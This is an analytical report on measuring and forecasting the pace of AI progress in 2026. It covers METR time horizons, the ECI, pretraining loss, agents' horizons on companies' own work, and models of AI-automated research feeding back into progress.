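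**Tests for trend breaks** fit separate trends before and after each of many possible dates, then pick the date that reduces the error most. Choosing the date after seeing the data makes any break look more convincing than it is, so the evidence has to be stronger than for a date chosen in advance. Requiring a minimum length for each stretch also helps. When Jones and colleagues allowed breaks in American productivity growth, they required every stretch to last at least 20 years. Claims of a break in AI progress, by contrast, are often based on the last two or three models.

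None of these methods can correct for distortions in the measure of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between about two and thirty minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although each is a tenfold increase. If models improved at a steady pace, their horizons would rise quickly through the flat range and more slowly after it. A test might correctly detect both changes in the horizon trend even though the pace of AI progress had stayed the same.

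### The S-curve that put the turning point in the past

The best-known attempt to show that AI progress has stopped being exponential ran into several of these problems. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (9 February 2026), Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania reanalysed METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). METR had argued that an S-curve fitted to its data would have an inflection point far in the future. Ge and the Bastanis fitted one with an inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper.

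They also proposed a reason for the slowdown. Their second model multiplies two abilities:

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

Base is the ability a model gains from its size, data and training other than reasoning training. The reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training, and the γs (gammas) are constants. Base and reasoning ability each follow their own S-curve. The fitted inflection point for base ability is 21 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and for reasoning it is 6 June 2026. On this account, base ability was already levelling off because scaling had become too expensive, and reasoning kept total progress looking exponential. Without another breakthrough of that size, total progress would level off too.

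Ge and the Bastanis tried exponentials and flexible curves called splines in place of the two S-curves, and compared the errors. The table's square roots and last column make the results easier to interpret.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Square root, in minutes | What the fitting procedure aimed at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 | Horizons in minutes |
| Base and reasoning, S-curves | 204 | 14 | Success on individual tasks |
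| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 | Logarithm of horizons |
| Base and reasoning, splines | 512 | 23 | Success on individual tasks |
| Base and reasoning, exponentials | 2,875 | 54 | Success on individual tasks |

The table scores every curve by its errors in minutes, which favours the single S-curve because it was the only one fitted to minimise them. It has the lowest error by a wide margin, and a penalty for its extra parameter would not change the ranking. With 15 observations, the penalty is 2.7 points of BIC, while the lower error improves BIC by 38 points. The model with two exponentials, in the last row, shows how much the fitting target matters. It includes METR's curve as a special case, in which the reasoning term is practically zero, so with the same target it could hardly have fitted worse than METR's curve, yet its error is more than eight times as large.

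Squared errors in minutes also give nearly all the weight to the newest models. Suppose the newest model has a horizon of 160 minutes and an early one has a horizon of one minute. A curve that misses the newest model by 10% is off by 16 minutes, for a squared error of 256. A curve that puts the early model at ten minutes is off by nine minutes, for a squared error of 81. If the errors are measured in logarithms instead, the tenfold miss counts several hundred times as much as the 10% miss.

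The single S-curve could fit the early years badly and add almost nothing to its total error. Its inflection point depends mainly on the eight models from September 2024 onwards, a period of 14 months. Even someone who cares about hours rather than doublings should give the newest horizons less weight, because they are the least certain when measured in minutes.

The paper is more cautious than its reputation suggests. Ge and the Bastanis call continued exponential growth plausible, accept that data alone can't rule out either path, and acknowledge that the comparison of errors is unfair. They say they want to show how fragile exponential forecasts are. But they go further in the abstract, where they deny that the data support exponential growth even over short horizons, and in the conclusion, where they describe progress as "plateauing or possibly linear". The conference version, *Position*,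 has the blunter subtitle "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially", though they still say there that they aren't making a rigorous forecast, and they add a call for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

### What happened to the curve

Data published before the paper came out already cast doubt on the single S-curve. The ceiling of such a curve is twice its level at the inflection point. METR gives GPT-5, released two months after the supposed inflection, a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. If the curve passed close to that value, its ceiling was at most about four and a half hours. But on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper, METR had published a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models in the paper.

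The reading for Opus 4.5 was too uncertain to refute the curve on its own, but the next readings did refute it. METR added Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the paper's date. The 95% interval that Cotra reports for it starts at 5.3 hours, which is above the curve's ceiling. The comparison is not exact, because METR had moved to a larger set of tasks by then. Astral Codex Ten shows the next model plotted against the curve and ranks the forecast first in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame". Third place goes to the United Nations, whose population forecasters kept expecting falling birth rates to level off.

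The model with two S-curves held up longer because its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then levelled off. METR's November update still describes rapid improvement, which is evidence against the model. But the model allows for new breakthroughs, so its supporters could add a third S-curve to account for the improvement. Unless they say beforehand what would count as a breakthrough, no result will refute the model.

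Forecasters who trusted the exponential also underestimated progress in early 2026, though by less than those who expected an S-curve. In January, Cotra calculated that the old trend, with a doubling time of seven months, would bring horizons to somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Her own median was 24 hours, to allow for a possible speed-up. By March she expected more than 100 hours, if horizons that long could still be measured.

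### Seeing an acceleration too soon

A few noisy points can just as easily suggest an acceleration that isn't real. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. The apparent speedup in 2025 covers only about 230 days, enough for 1.7 doublings at the new pace and 1.1 at the long-run pace. The two results differ by a factor of 1.5, which is less than one standard deviation of the noise assumed above.

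Greenblatt concluded only that progress was probably somewhat faster than before, which was about as much as the data could support. Later measurements showed a marked acceleration, so this early reading was correct, but someone who had announced a new trend from the same evidence would have been right only by luck.

Automatic detectors also make mistakes, especially on noisy data. *Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025) tested one on simulated data. With little noise, the detector found 95% of the true accelerations and raised a false alarm in 5% of the other series. With a lot of noise, it found 85% and raised a false alarm in 15%. If one series in ten is really accelerating, about six in ten alarms at high noise will be false. The paper's definition of acceleration also requires only a positive third derivative, which any ordinary exponential has, so a detector built strictly on that definition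 would flag even compound interest at a fixed rate.

Progress may look faster than it is when developers release models more often, because a chart of releases then has more points. Epoch AI therefore repeated its analysis with one value per day instead of one per release, and its main conclusions held.

### When to announce a break

Before new data arrive, a forecaster should decide which measure and scale to use, what the old growth rate was, and how much scatter around the trend is normal. For time horizons, the scale should be logarithmic, and the tasks must include some much longer than the longest horizon the old trend predicts. A reasonable rule is then to announce a slowdown once two leading models in a row, from different developers, fall more than two standard deviations below the old trend and a second measure, built from different tasks, also shows a slowdown.

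One low reading is not enough to show a slowdown, because forecasters check every new model. If twelve leading models appear in a year and the trend has not changed, there is a 24% chance that at least one will fall two standard deviations below it by luck. The chance that two in a row will do so is under 1% if their errors are independent. Models tested on the same tasks don't have independent errors, so the second measure has to use different tasks. The same rule works for an acceleration, with the sign reversed.

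At that point the forecaster can announce that progress has slowed, but not yet that it is linear. To claim a straight line, the forecaster should record two forecasts that day, a straight line and a slower exponential, and wait until data from later models fit one of them better by the same margin. If AI progress turned linear in December 2026 after doubling every 3.6 months, and the noise were 0.5, the announcement of a slowdown would probably come around the start of 2028, and the announcement of a straight line no earlier than spring 2029.

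## What do measures of AI progress show in late 2026?

By early December 2026, the main benchmarks did not indicate a slowdown. Scores were rising about as fast as in 2025, and the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models had been falling several times faster since February. The best evidence for a slowdown comes from OpenAI and Google, where the tasks AI models can complete in the companies' own work are much shorter than benchmarks suggest. This is strong evidence about how capable the models are, but so far it is weak evidence about how fast they are improving.

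### How each measure would register the change

Time horizons would show a shift from exponential to linear progress most clearly, because they are measured in hours, which have a true zero. If horizons had doubled every 3.6 months until now and then grew linearly at their current speed, the next three doublings would take about 5, 10 and 21 months. If exponential growth continued at the same rate, all three would take less than 11 months in total.

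If horizons began to grow linearly, the ECI would flatten, because it rises by roughly the same number of points each time the horizon doubles. Between o3 and GPT-5.4 Pro, the leading score rose by about 13 points a year, or about four per doubling if horizons were doubling every 3.6 months at the time. At that rate per doubling, the index would gain about 7 points in the first year after the switch to linear growth, 3 in the second and 2 in the third.

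Loss is harder to interpret. Researchers usually describe it with a scaling law of the form

loss = E + a · C^(−b)

where C is training compute, E is the part of the text that no model could predict, and a and b are constants. If compute grows by a constant percentage a year while algorithms stand still, the second term shrinks by a constant percentage a year, so each year's fall in loss is smaller than the last. A gently flattening curve is therefore what steady exponential scaling produces. Only a curve that flattens faster than that points to a slowdown, and a straight or steepening one means that something besides steady scaling is at work.

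| Measure | Steady exponential | Linear from now on | Faster than exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Every doubling takes 3.6 months | Next doublings take 5, 10 and 21 months | Doubling times keep shrinking |
| ECI | Straight line, about 13 points a year | About 7 points, then 3, then 2 | Line keeps bending upwards |
| Pretraining loss | Each year's fall is a little smaller | Flattens much sooner | Falls in a straight line or steepens |
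| Horizon on companies' own work | Constant doubling time, whatever the level | Each doubling takes twice as long as the last | Doubling times keep shrinking |

A single upward bend in the ECI shortens the doubling time but does not make growth superexponential, because the doubling time is constant again after the bend. Superexponential growth would require the doubling time to keep shrinking, either through repeated bends or continuously. A forecaster who has seen only one bend can't tell which kind of growth will come next.

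### Time horizons still double within months

METR changed the tasks behind its time horizons twice in 2026. The January revision, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. About four engineers typically attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid human time for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's figure instead.

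The measured rate of progress depends heavily on the choice of tasks. The horizons of models released since 2023 doubled every 165 days with the old set of tasks and every 131 days with the new set, although most of the models were the same. For models released since 2024, the doubling time fell from 109 days to 89, which raises annual growth from tenfold to 17-fold. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, in a series that kept the old measurements for the three earliest models.

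Kinniment and colleagues changed the tasks again for METR's November update, which gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months (about 110 days). This falls between January's figures for models since 2023 and for models since 2024. As far as results from different tasks can be compared, the update confirms the fast pace of recent years and shows neither further acceleration nor a slowdown.

ErnestScribbler's finding that doubling times move by less than 10% is reassuring about the human times, but not about the choice of tasks, which that analysis did not change. January's change of tasks moved the doubling time since 2023 by about 21%. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the models' confidence intervals by 14%, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The exponential shape looks more secure than the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian point out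 that release dates aren't used to estimate the horizons, so the method doesn't force the points onto an exponential curve, and they don't dispute that one appears.

The newest measurements are also the least certain. In the January set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the other 26. If those estimates were double the true times, while the times for one-hour tasks were right, an apparent rise from one hour to 16 would really be a rise from one hour to eight. That is three doublings instead of four, so a doubling time measured as 3.6 months would really be 4.8.

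Even with errors of this kind, a shift to linear growth would soon be noticeable. After one year, exponential growth would have produced a tenfold increase and linear growth a 3.3-fold increase, so METR's estimates would have to be three times too high for linear growth to look exponential. After two years they would have to be 18 times too high, which would mean counting a task as 100 hours of work when a professional could finish it in five and a half.

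The November tasks include some that take people far longer than those in the original set, and others that are more open-ended. Models did badly on the open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are single measurements, so they can't show a trend, but they suggest that the 3.6-month doubling applies to work whose results a computer can check. Developers can use reinforcement learning directly on such work, whereas it is much harder to reward a model for choosing a good research direction.

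### One bend in the ECI, or two?

The leading score on the ECI has one clear bend over time. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread, dates the bend to mid or late 2024 and finds a nearly straight line on either side, with the slope roughly doubling. Measured in hours of work, the trend would be two exponentials, the second with half the doubling time of the first. Epoch AI connects the faster pace with reasoning models, but notes that several things changed within the same few months: developers used more reinforcement learning, gave models more compute while they answered, and had them write out their reasoning.

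When nostalgebraist separates the data by company, only OpenAI's models show a speedup in 2024. Those models then led the index for a while, so the industry-wide trend sped up too. Anthropic's models kept their earlier pace until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. This fits METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace since October 2025 has been double its pace between March 2024 and October 2025. The interval for that estimate runs from 1.3 to 3, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

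Yet the leading score did not speed up twice. Anthropic's scores rose a little faster before their bend than OpenAI's did before theirs, and the same was true after the bends. Anthropic therefore caught up, took the lead, and continued the line at a similar slope. As a result, Anthropic's own scores show an acceleration in late 2025, although the best score from any company has followed a straight line since 2024.

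This is some evidence against superexponential growth. Each company's speed doubled once, at a different time, which looks more like a one-off gain spreading from firm to firm than like growth that feeds on itself. The evidence is not strong, because Anthropic's trend since the bend rests on few models, and people disagree about whether late reasoning training or help from AI caused the bend. Outsiders also lack the data to settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

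The ECI and the time horizons both sped up in 2024, but they are not very independent evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI warns that its evidence of acceleration comes mostly from programming and mathematics, where developers have concentrated their training and a computer can mark the answers. The one measure that showed no acceleration, WeirdML V2, allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that developers have largely neglected in recent training. Both the ECI and the time horizons would speed up if models began improving faster at problems with checkable answers, even if everything else improved at the old pace.

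### Pretraining loss broke its trend in February

Loss gives a different view of progress because measuring it requires no tasks. A tester shows the base model a text and looks up the probability the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. OpenAI measures loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training.

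On that sample GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These differences look tiny. In terms of probability, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a typical chance of 37%, GPT-4 gave it 40%, and the model at 0.76 gave it 47%. (These are geometric means.)

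Cotra and Denain fitted their two segments to OpenAI's figures for models since GPT-3.5, leaving out its unreleased internal model. Loss falls by 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR has since given a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. Even a fourfold speed-up is the opposite of the flattening that steady scaling would produce.

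Loss fell less steadily in the early segment than the fitted line suggests. It dropped by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which would take more than three and a half years at the fitted rate, then hardly moved from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, which Don't Worry About the Vase notes scored about the same as GPT-5.5. Part of the flat stretch therefore reflects what OpenAI chose to build, since it reached the loss of a 2026 model more than a year earlier by building a larger one, then went back to models with higher loss.

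That fits a much more mundane explanation of the break. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described the model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. With a working method, OpenAI could then use compute that it had been unable to use before. Outsiders estimate that a large training run takes three to four months, so the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 left enough time for another. gw doesn't insist that this is what happened, but treats it as the null hypothesis that other explanations must beat.

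The backlog explanation for 2026 is a good null hypothesis, and the next few models can test it. Loss fell by about 0.04 a year on average over the roughly three and a half years from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76. If progress in 2026 came only from clearing a backlog, the pace should drop back towards that average, and getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about a year and a half. At the rate since February, it would take under five months. OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" between about 0.70 and 0.68, where the typical probability of the correct next token reaches 50%.

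Measurement problems could account for some of the chart's shape. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the figures may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could make later models look worse and the flat stretch flatter. It would not explain a steep fall in 2026 unless the tokens changed again. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI scaling, suspects that the whole shape is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that its sample is small. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. That would help in forecasting a slowdown, because it could show whether OpenAI had found better methods or only used more training compute.

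Anthropic's loss curve is the only outside check so far. Kaplan published it on 4 December in response to OpenAI, partly to help companies agree on measures for pacing AI development. According to Techkoll, METR sees a faster fall in 2026 there too, but a less distinct one, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling during the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies use different texts, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared, not their levels. If a new discovery had transformed pretraining across the industry, one might expect similar breaks at both companies. The sharper break at OpenAI, where progress had stalled, fits gw's account better.

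### Why the indexes did not bend with the loss

A model that predicts text better ought to be more capable, so a break in the loss should probably show up in test scores. Three METR researchers addressed the absence of such a break in a short research note on 5 December. According to Techkoll's description of the note, neither the ECI nor METR's own combined score, the METR Capability Index (MCI), has a break that matches the one in OpenAI's loss.

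The researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, the text they write while working on a problem. A model that makes good use of 50,000 tokens of reasoning can beat one that makes good use of only 5,000, even if both predict the next token equally well. The ECI and MCI let models use output tokens flexibly, so their scores reflect both abilities, while loss measures only next-token prediction.

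An index can rise in a straight line while the two sources of its gains change pace. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the leading score rises 13 points a year, and that in 2025 better pretraining contributes 2 of those points and better use of tokens contributes 11. If the split in 2026 is 8 and 5, the index still rises 13 points, even though the loss is improving much faster.

Half of this explanation is well supported. Kaplan reports that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved capability, on the ECI among other measures, with almost no change in loss, which fits OpenAI's flat stretch up to late 2025. The other half requires that gains from token use slowed in 2026 by about as much as gains from pretraining grew. That would be quite a coincidence, and METR offers the idea only as a possible explanation, in a format that gets less review than its reports.

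More simply, the index may have sped up by too little to notice. If its growth had risen from 13 to 16 points a year in February, the leading score would have been about two points higher by November. Testers could tell the two explanations apart by limiting every model to the same small number of output tokens. If METR's researchers are right, scores under that limit should start rising faster in early 2026, at the same time as the change in the loss trend.

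If the example above is roughly right, the ECI's straight line is the sum of a fading source of gains and one that has just surged, much like a long exponential built from successive S-curves. If the surge came from a backlog of pretraining work, it will fade too, and the line will stay straight only if a third source of gains replaces it. Anyone extrapolating the ECI from its chart alone would have no warning of this.

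### Shorter tasks, and slower growth, on real work

Benchmarks use predefined tasks with a definite end. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, instead tracks how its staff use coding agents in their own research, including what the agents cost, how much code people change and how many experiments they run. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running finished models.

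Naam compares these data, and similar data from Google, with horizons projected from ECI scores. In the like-for-like comparison, which uses the same model each company measured, the projected horizon is 33 times the measured one for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. The best model on the market on 1 September had a projected 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's measured horizon and 177 times Google's. The measured horizons were therefore about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

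The 80% success horizon is twelve minutes, yet the success rate on tasks of two to four hours is nearly 50%. Together, these figures imply a 50% horizon of roughly two hours, about ten times the 80% horizon. Success on real work evidently falls only slowly as tasks get longer, and it depends heavily on the type of task.

Naam responds to three objections from critics. One is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies. That could affect the larger gaps, but not the figures of 33 and 41, which compare each model with itself. Another is that the ECI may be the wrong basis for projecting horizons. This objection has some merit, because the projection reaches 26.7 hours and METR trusted its earlier tasks only up to 16 hours.

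The objection about impossible tasks is the strongest. Suppose a model's 80% horizon is normally a fifth of its 50% horizon, and that 15% of real work tasks fail whatever their length, perhaps because the agent lacks a permission or the request makes no sense. To reach 80% overall, the model must succeed at 94% of the remaining tasks, which on METR's S-shaped curve requires them to be another five times shorter. If more than a fifth of tasks were impossible, the model could not reach 80% at any task length. A 15% share of impossible tasks could therefore explain a factor of five, but that would still leave a factor of six or seven unexplained at OpenAI.

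The level of the real-work horizon hardly matters to whether growth is becoming linear. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so a real-work horizon that grew at METR's pace would follow the same curve as the benchmark, 18 months behind. A constant share of impossible tasks would not change the growth rate either. Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon on internal work grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies, which does bear on whether progress is slowing.

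Over four months, the horizon should have grown about 2.2-fold if it doubled every 3.6 months, and about 1.5-fold at the old seven-month pace. That difference is smaller than the expected error in a single reading, and there is no older trend on the same kind of work to compare the reading with. The tasks probably changed as well, because staff tend to give an agent harder jobs once they find it can handle easy ones. This would hold the measured horizon down while the agent improved.

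Still, this series deserves the most attention because it comes closest to measuring what people want from AI, and it could show fairly soon whether growth is exponential or linear. If OpenAI keeps publishing it with a stable definition of a task, the figures should grow about tenfold from June 2026 to June 2027 on METR's exponential trend, or 3.3-fold on a straight line that starts at the same pace.

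### The latest readings

| Indicator | Reading | Direction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon | Doubles about every 3.6 months | Exponential, faster than the 2019–2025 trend | Changing tasks, and few human times for the longest ones |
| ECI, best model from any company | Nearly straight since 2024, at about twice the earlier slope | Steady | Leans towards programming and mathematics |
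| ECI, Anthropic only | About twice as fast since October 2025 | One bend upwards | Few models, interval from 1.3 to 3 times |
| OpenAI pretraining loss | Falls 0.156 a year since February 2026, after 0.022 | Accelerating | May be two years of delayed work arriving at once |
| Anthropic pretraining loss | Falls somewhat faster in 2026 | Mild acceleration | Different text from OpenAI's, less distinct break |
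| 80% horizon on OpenAI's own work | About 12 minutes | Growing more slowly than METR's trend | Only four months, and the mix of tasks can change |

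## Could AI that does AI research keep progress accelerating?

In the idea production function, a constant research force produces exponential progress only if φ is exactly 1. Otherwise research effort has to keep growing, and companies will eventually run short of people to hire and money to pay them. AI could remove this limit, because if AI models do the research, every improvement in the models adds research effort. That could keep growth exponential, or speed it up, without new staff or chips. This is the best argument against a linear future, and in November 2026 it gained its first substantial evidence from inside a leading laboratory.

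### The feedback condition

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) supposes that AI can do every job in AI research while the supply of chips stays fixed. A company could then run far more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers, which would speed up research at once. Whether research keeps accelerating after that depends on which of two effects is stronger. Better software lets the same chips run more or cleverer automated researchers, but they make the easiest improvements first, so later ones are harder.

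A version of the idea production function covers both effects. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it as

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1 − β)

A is the efficiency of AI software, L is research labour and δ (delta) is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1, and is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, so 1 − β is the φ of the earlier equation. Once AI does all the research, labour equals the amount of compute, C, times the efficiency of the software that runs on it. Putting C · A in place of L gives

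dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1 + λ − β)

With fixed compute, growth is exponential if the exponent on A is exactly 1 and faster than exponential if it is higher, which happens when λ is greater than β. The ratio λ/β is the number of times software efficiency eventually doubles for each doubling of research effort, so faster-than-exponential growth requires a ratio above 1. Linear growth requires an exponent of zero, and the ratio would have to fall to one half for that if λ is 1, or to one third if λ is 0.5. A loop with a ratio below 1 can therefore still grow much faster than linearly.

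To judge whether the condition holds, Forethought compares the past pace of software progress with the growth in the number of researchers. The compute needed to train an image-recognition model to a given standard halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. For translation and Go, it halved every four to six months. The training efficiency of language models doubled about every eight months (with a 95% interval from 5 to 14). The amount of text a dollar buys at equal performance doubled every 3.6 months, partly because of cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Forethought settles on a doubling time of six months for software efficiency and concludes that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, so the condition is probably met.

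Counting only people makes the condition look easy to meet, though. In the figures Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used, OpenAI's staff grew 1.6-fold a year, which means it doubled every 18 months, while software doubled three times in the same period. But compute for experiments grew too, perhaps 3.3-fold a year. If the two inputs contributed equally, doubling both yields about 1.7 doublings of software, and doubling labour alone yields only 0.8.

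The answer depends largely on whether better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If it does, the same chips can run more experiments, so both inputs grow and the loop accelerates. Forethought points out that efficiency gains have worked this way in the past. If experiments are informative only when they are as large as the newest models, only labour grows and the loop falls slightly short of accelerating. Even then, progress would be far from linear, because with these numbers each doubling would take only about 7% longer than the one before.

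Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour can substitute for compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Two versions of their model gave conflicting answers.

### Faster than exponential, without a blow-up

In the equation above, any growth that beats an exponential reaches infinity at a finite date, just as the curve for k = 0.9 did after 70 months. Ord shows that this comes from assuming a power of A. For a general rule dA/dt = f(A), growth eventually overtakes every exponential if f(A)/A, the percentage growth rate, rises without limit. A blow-up requires more. The integral

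∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level to infinity

has to be finite. It adds up the time needed for each small gain, so its value is the time until the level becomes infinite. If f(A) = A · log A, the growth rate keeps rising but the integral is infinite. The level then grows as an exponential of an exponential, which is extremely fast but finite on every date.

Few formulas fall into that gap, but real research has delays that widen it. People or machines have to design, train and test each model before it can help to build the next one. Ord calls the time this loop takes the generation time. If it can't fall below a month, at most twelve loops fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so the level never becomes infinite, however large the gains. The level can become infinite in a finite time only if the loops shorten fast enough. If the first takes two years and each later one takes half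 as long as the one before, infinitely many loops fit into four years. If they take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, the total time grows without limit, so the level stays finite at every date.

Ord doubts that generation times can get anywhere near zero. An AI system can rewrite the program that feeds it tasks and tools within seconds, but designing better pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines takes decades. Speeding up only the shortest of these processes would soon stop helping.

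Growth could still become linear if there is a limit to how short the generation time can get. Suppose each loop takes at least a month. If every loop improves AI by 10%, progress is exponential and the level rises 31-fold in three years. If every loop instead adds a fixed amount, equal to 10% of the starting level, progress is linear and the level rises 4.6-fold. Ord finds constant percentage gains quite plausible. Growth would then be superexponential while the loops were getting shorter, become exponential at a much higher rate, and finally level off. But automation alone doesn't guarantee constant percentage gains, so even a fully automated laboratory could in principle make linear progress.

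### What METR found at Anthropic

The outcome in these models depends on numbers that only AI companies can measure, and METR has come closest to seeing them. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks up to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal figures for benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

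METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times is still plausible. This estimate covers only well-specified tasks. The public evidence is mainly the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

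The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its pace. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, but thinks other factors probably mattered in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR also says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remain quite uncertain, so the redacted evidence may not be decisive. The public data are good evidence that Anthropic sped up, but readers largely have to trust the estimate of how much AI contributed.

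### How fast the researchers would have to work

AI has to make researchers much more than twice as fast to double overall progress, as Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from more training compute as well as better algorithms, and AI mainly helps with the algorithms. If algorithms used to supply between half and two-thirds of progress, they now have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3 times. Better algorithms require experiments as well as ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of Cotra's range, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted material.

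Cotra raises the figure to about 10 because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold gain from internal models, which seems consistent with her figure. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, and says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Either the gain rose very quickly over the summer or the staff are too optimistic.

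The using-up of easy ideas matters a great deal for a possible slowdown. Suppose AI makes labour about six times as productive, once, and algorithms start to improve at 2.5 times their old pace. Their pace then decays as

x(t) = 1/(1 − (1 − 1/x₀) · e^(−nt))

where x is the pace relative to the old one, x₀ is its starting value of 2.5, and n is the rate at which research effort was already growing without AI. Averaging the growth rates of staff and compute used above gives an n of 0.83 a year. The table assumes that algorithms were improving at a steady rate before the speed-up, and that training compute, which supplied the other third of progress, keeps growing as before.

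| Time since the speed-up | Overall pace if AI's help stays at sixfold | AI's help needed to stay at double pace |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 times the old pace | 6-fold |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 22-fold |
| 1 year | 1.2 | 75-fold |
| 2 years | 1.1 | 900-fold |

AI's help would have to grow about 12-fold every year just to keep progress at double the old pace. A 12-fold gain in October is consistent with AI having driven the speed-up for only about three months, which agrees with METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. These numbers are rough, and the speed-up would fade more slowly if research effort had been growing more slowly. But if AI stopped getting better at research, progress would not stay at double the old pace for long. It would return to the old exponential while hiring and compute kept growing, and become linear only if their growth faltered too.

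### The forecast for 2027

Five days after METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project used it to make a forecast. They estimate that AI alone now makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast (80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7). In the most aggressive of their model's forecasts from less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up of that size by November was below 4%.

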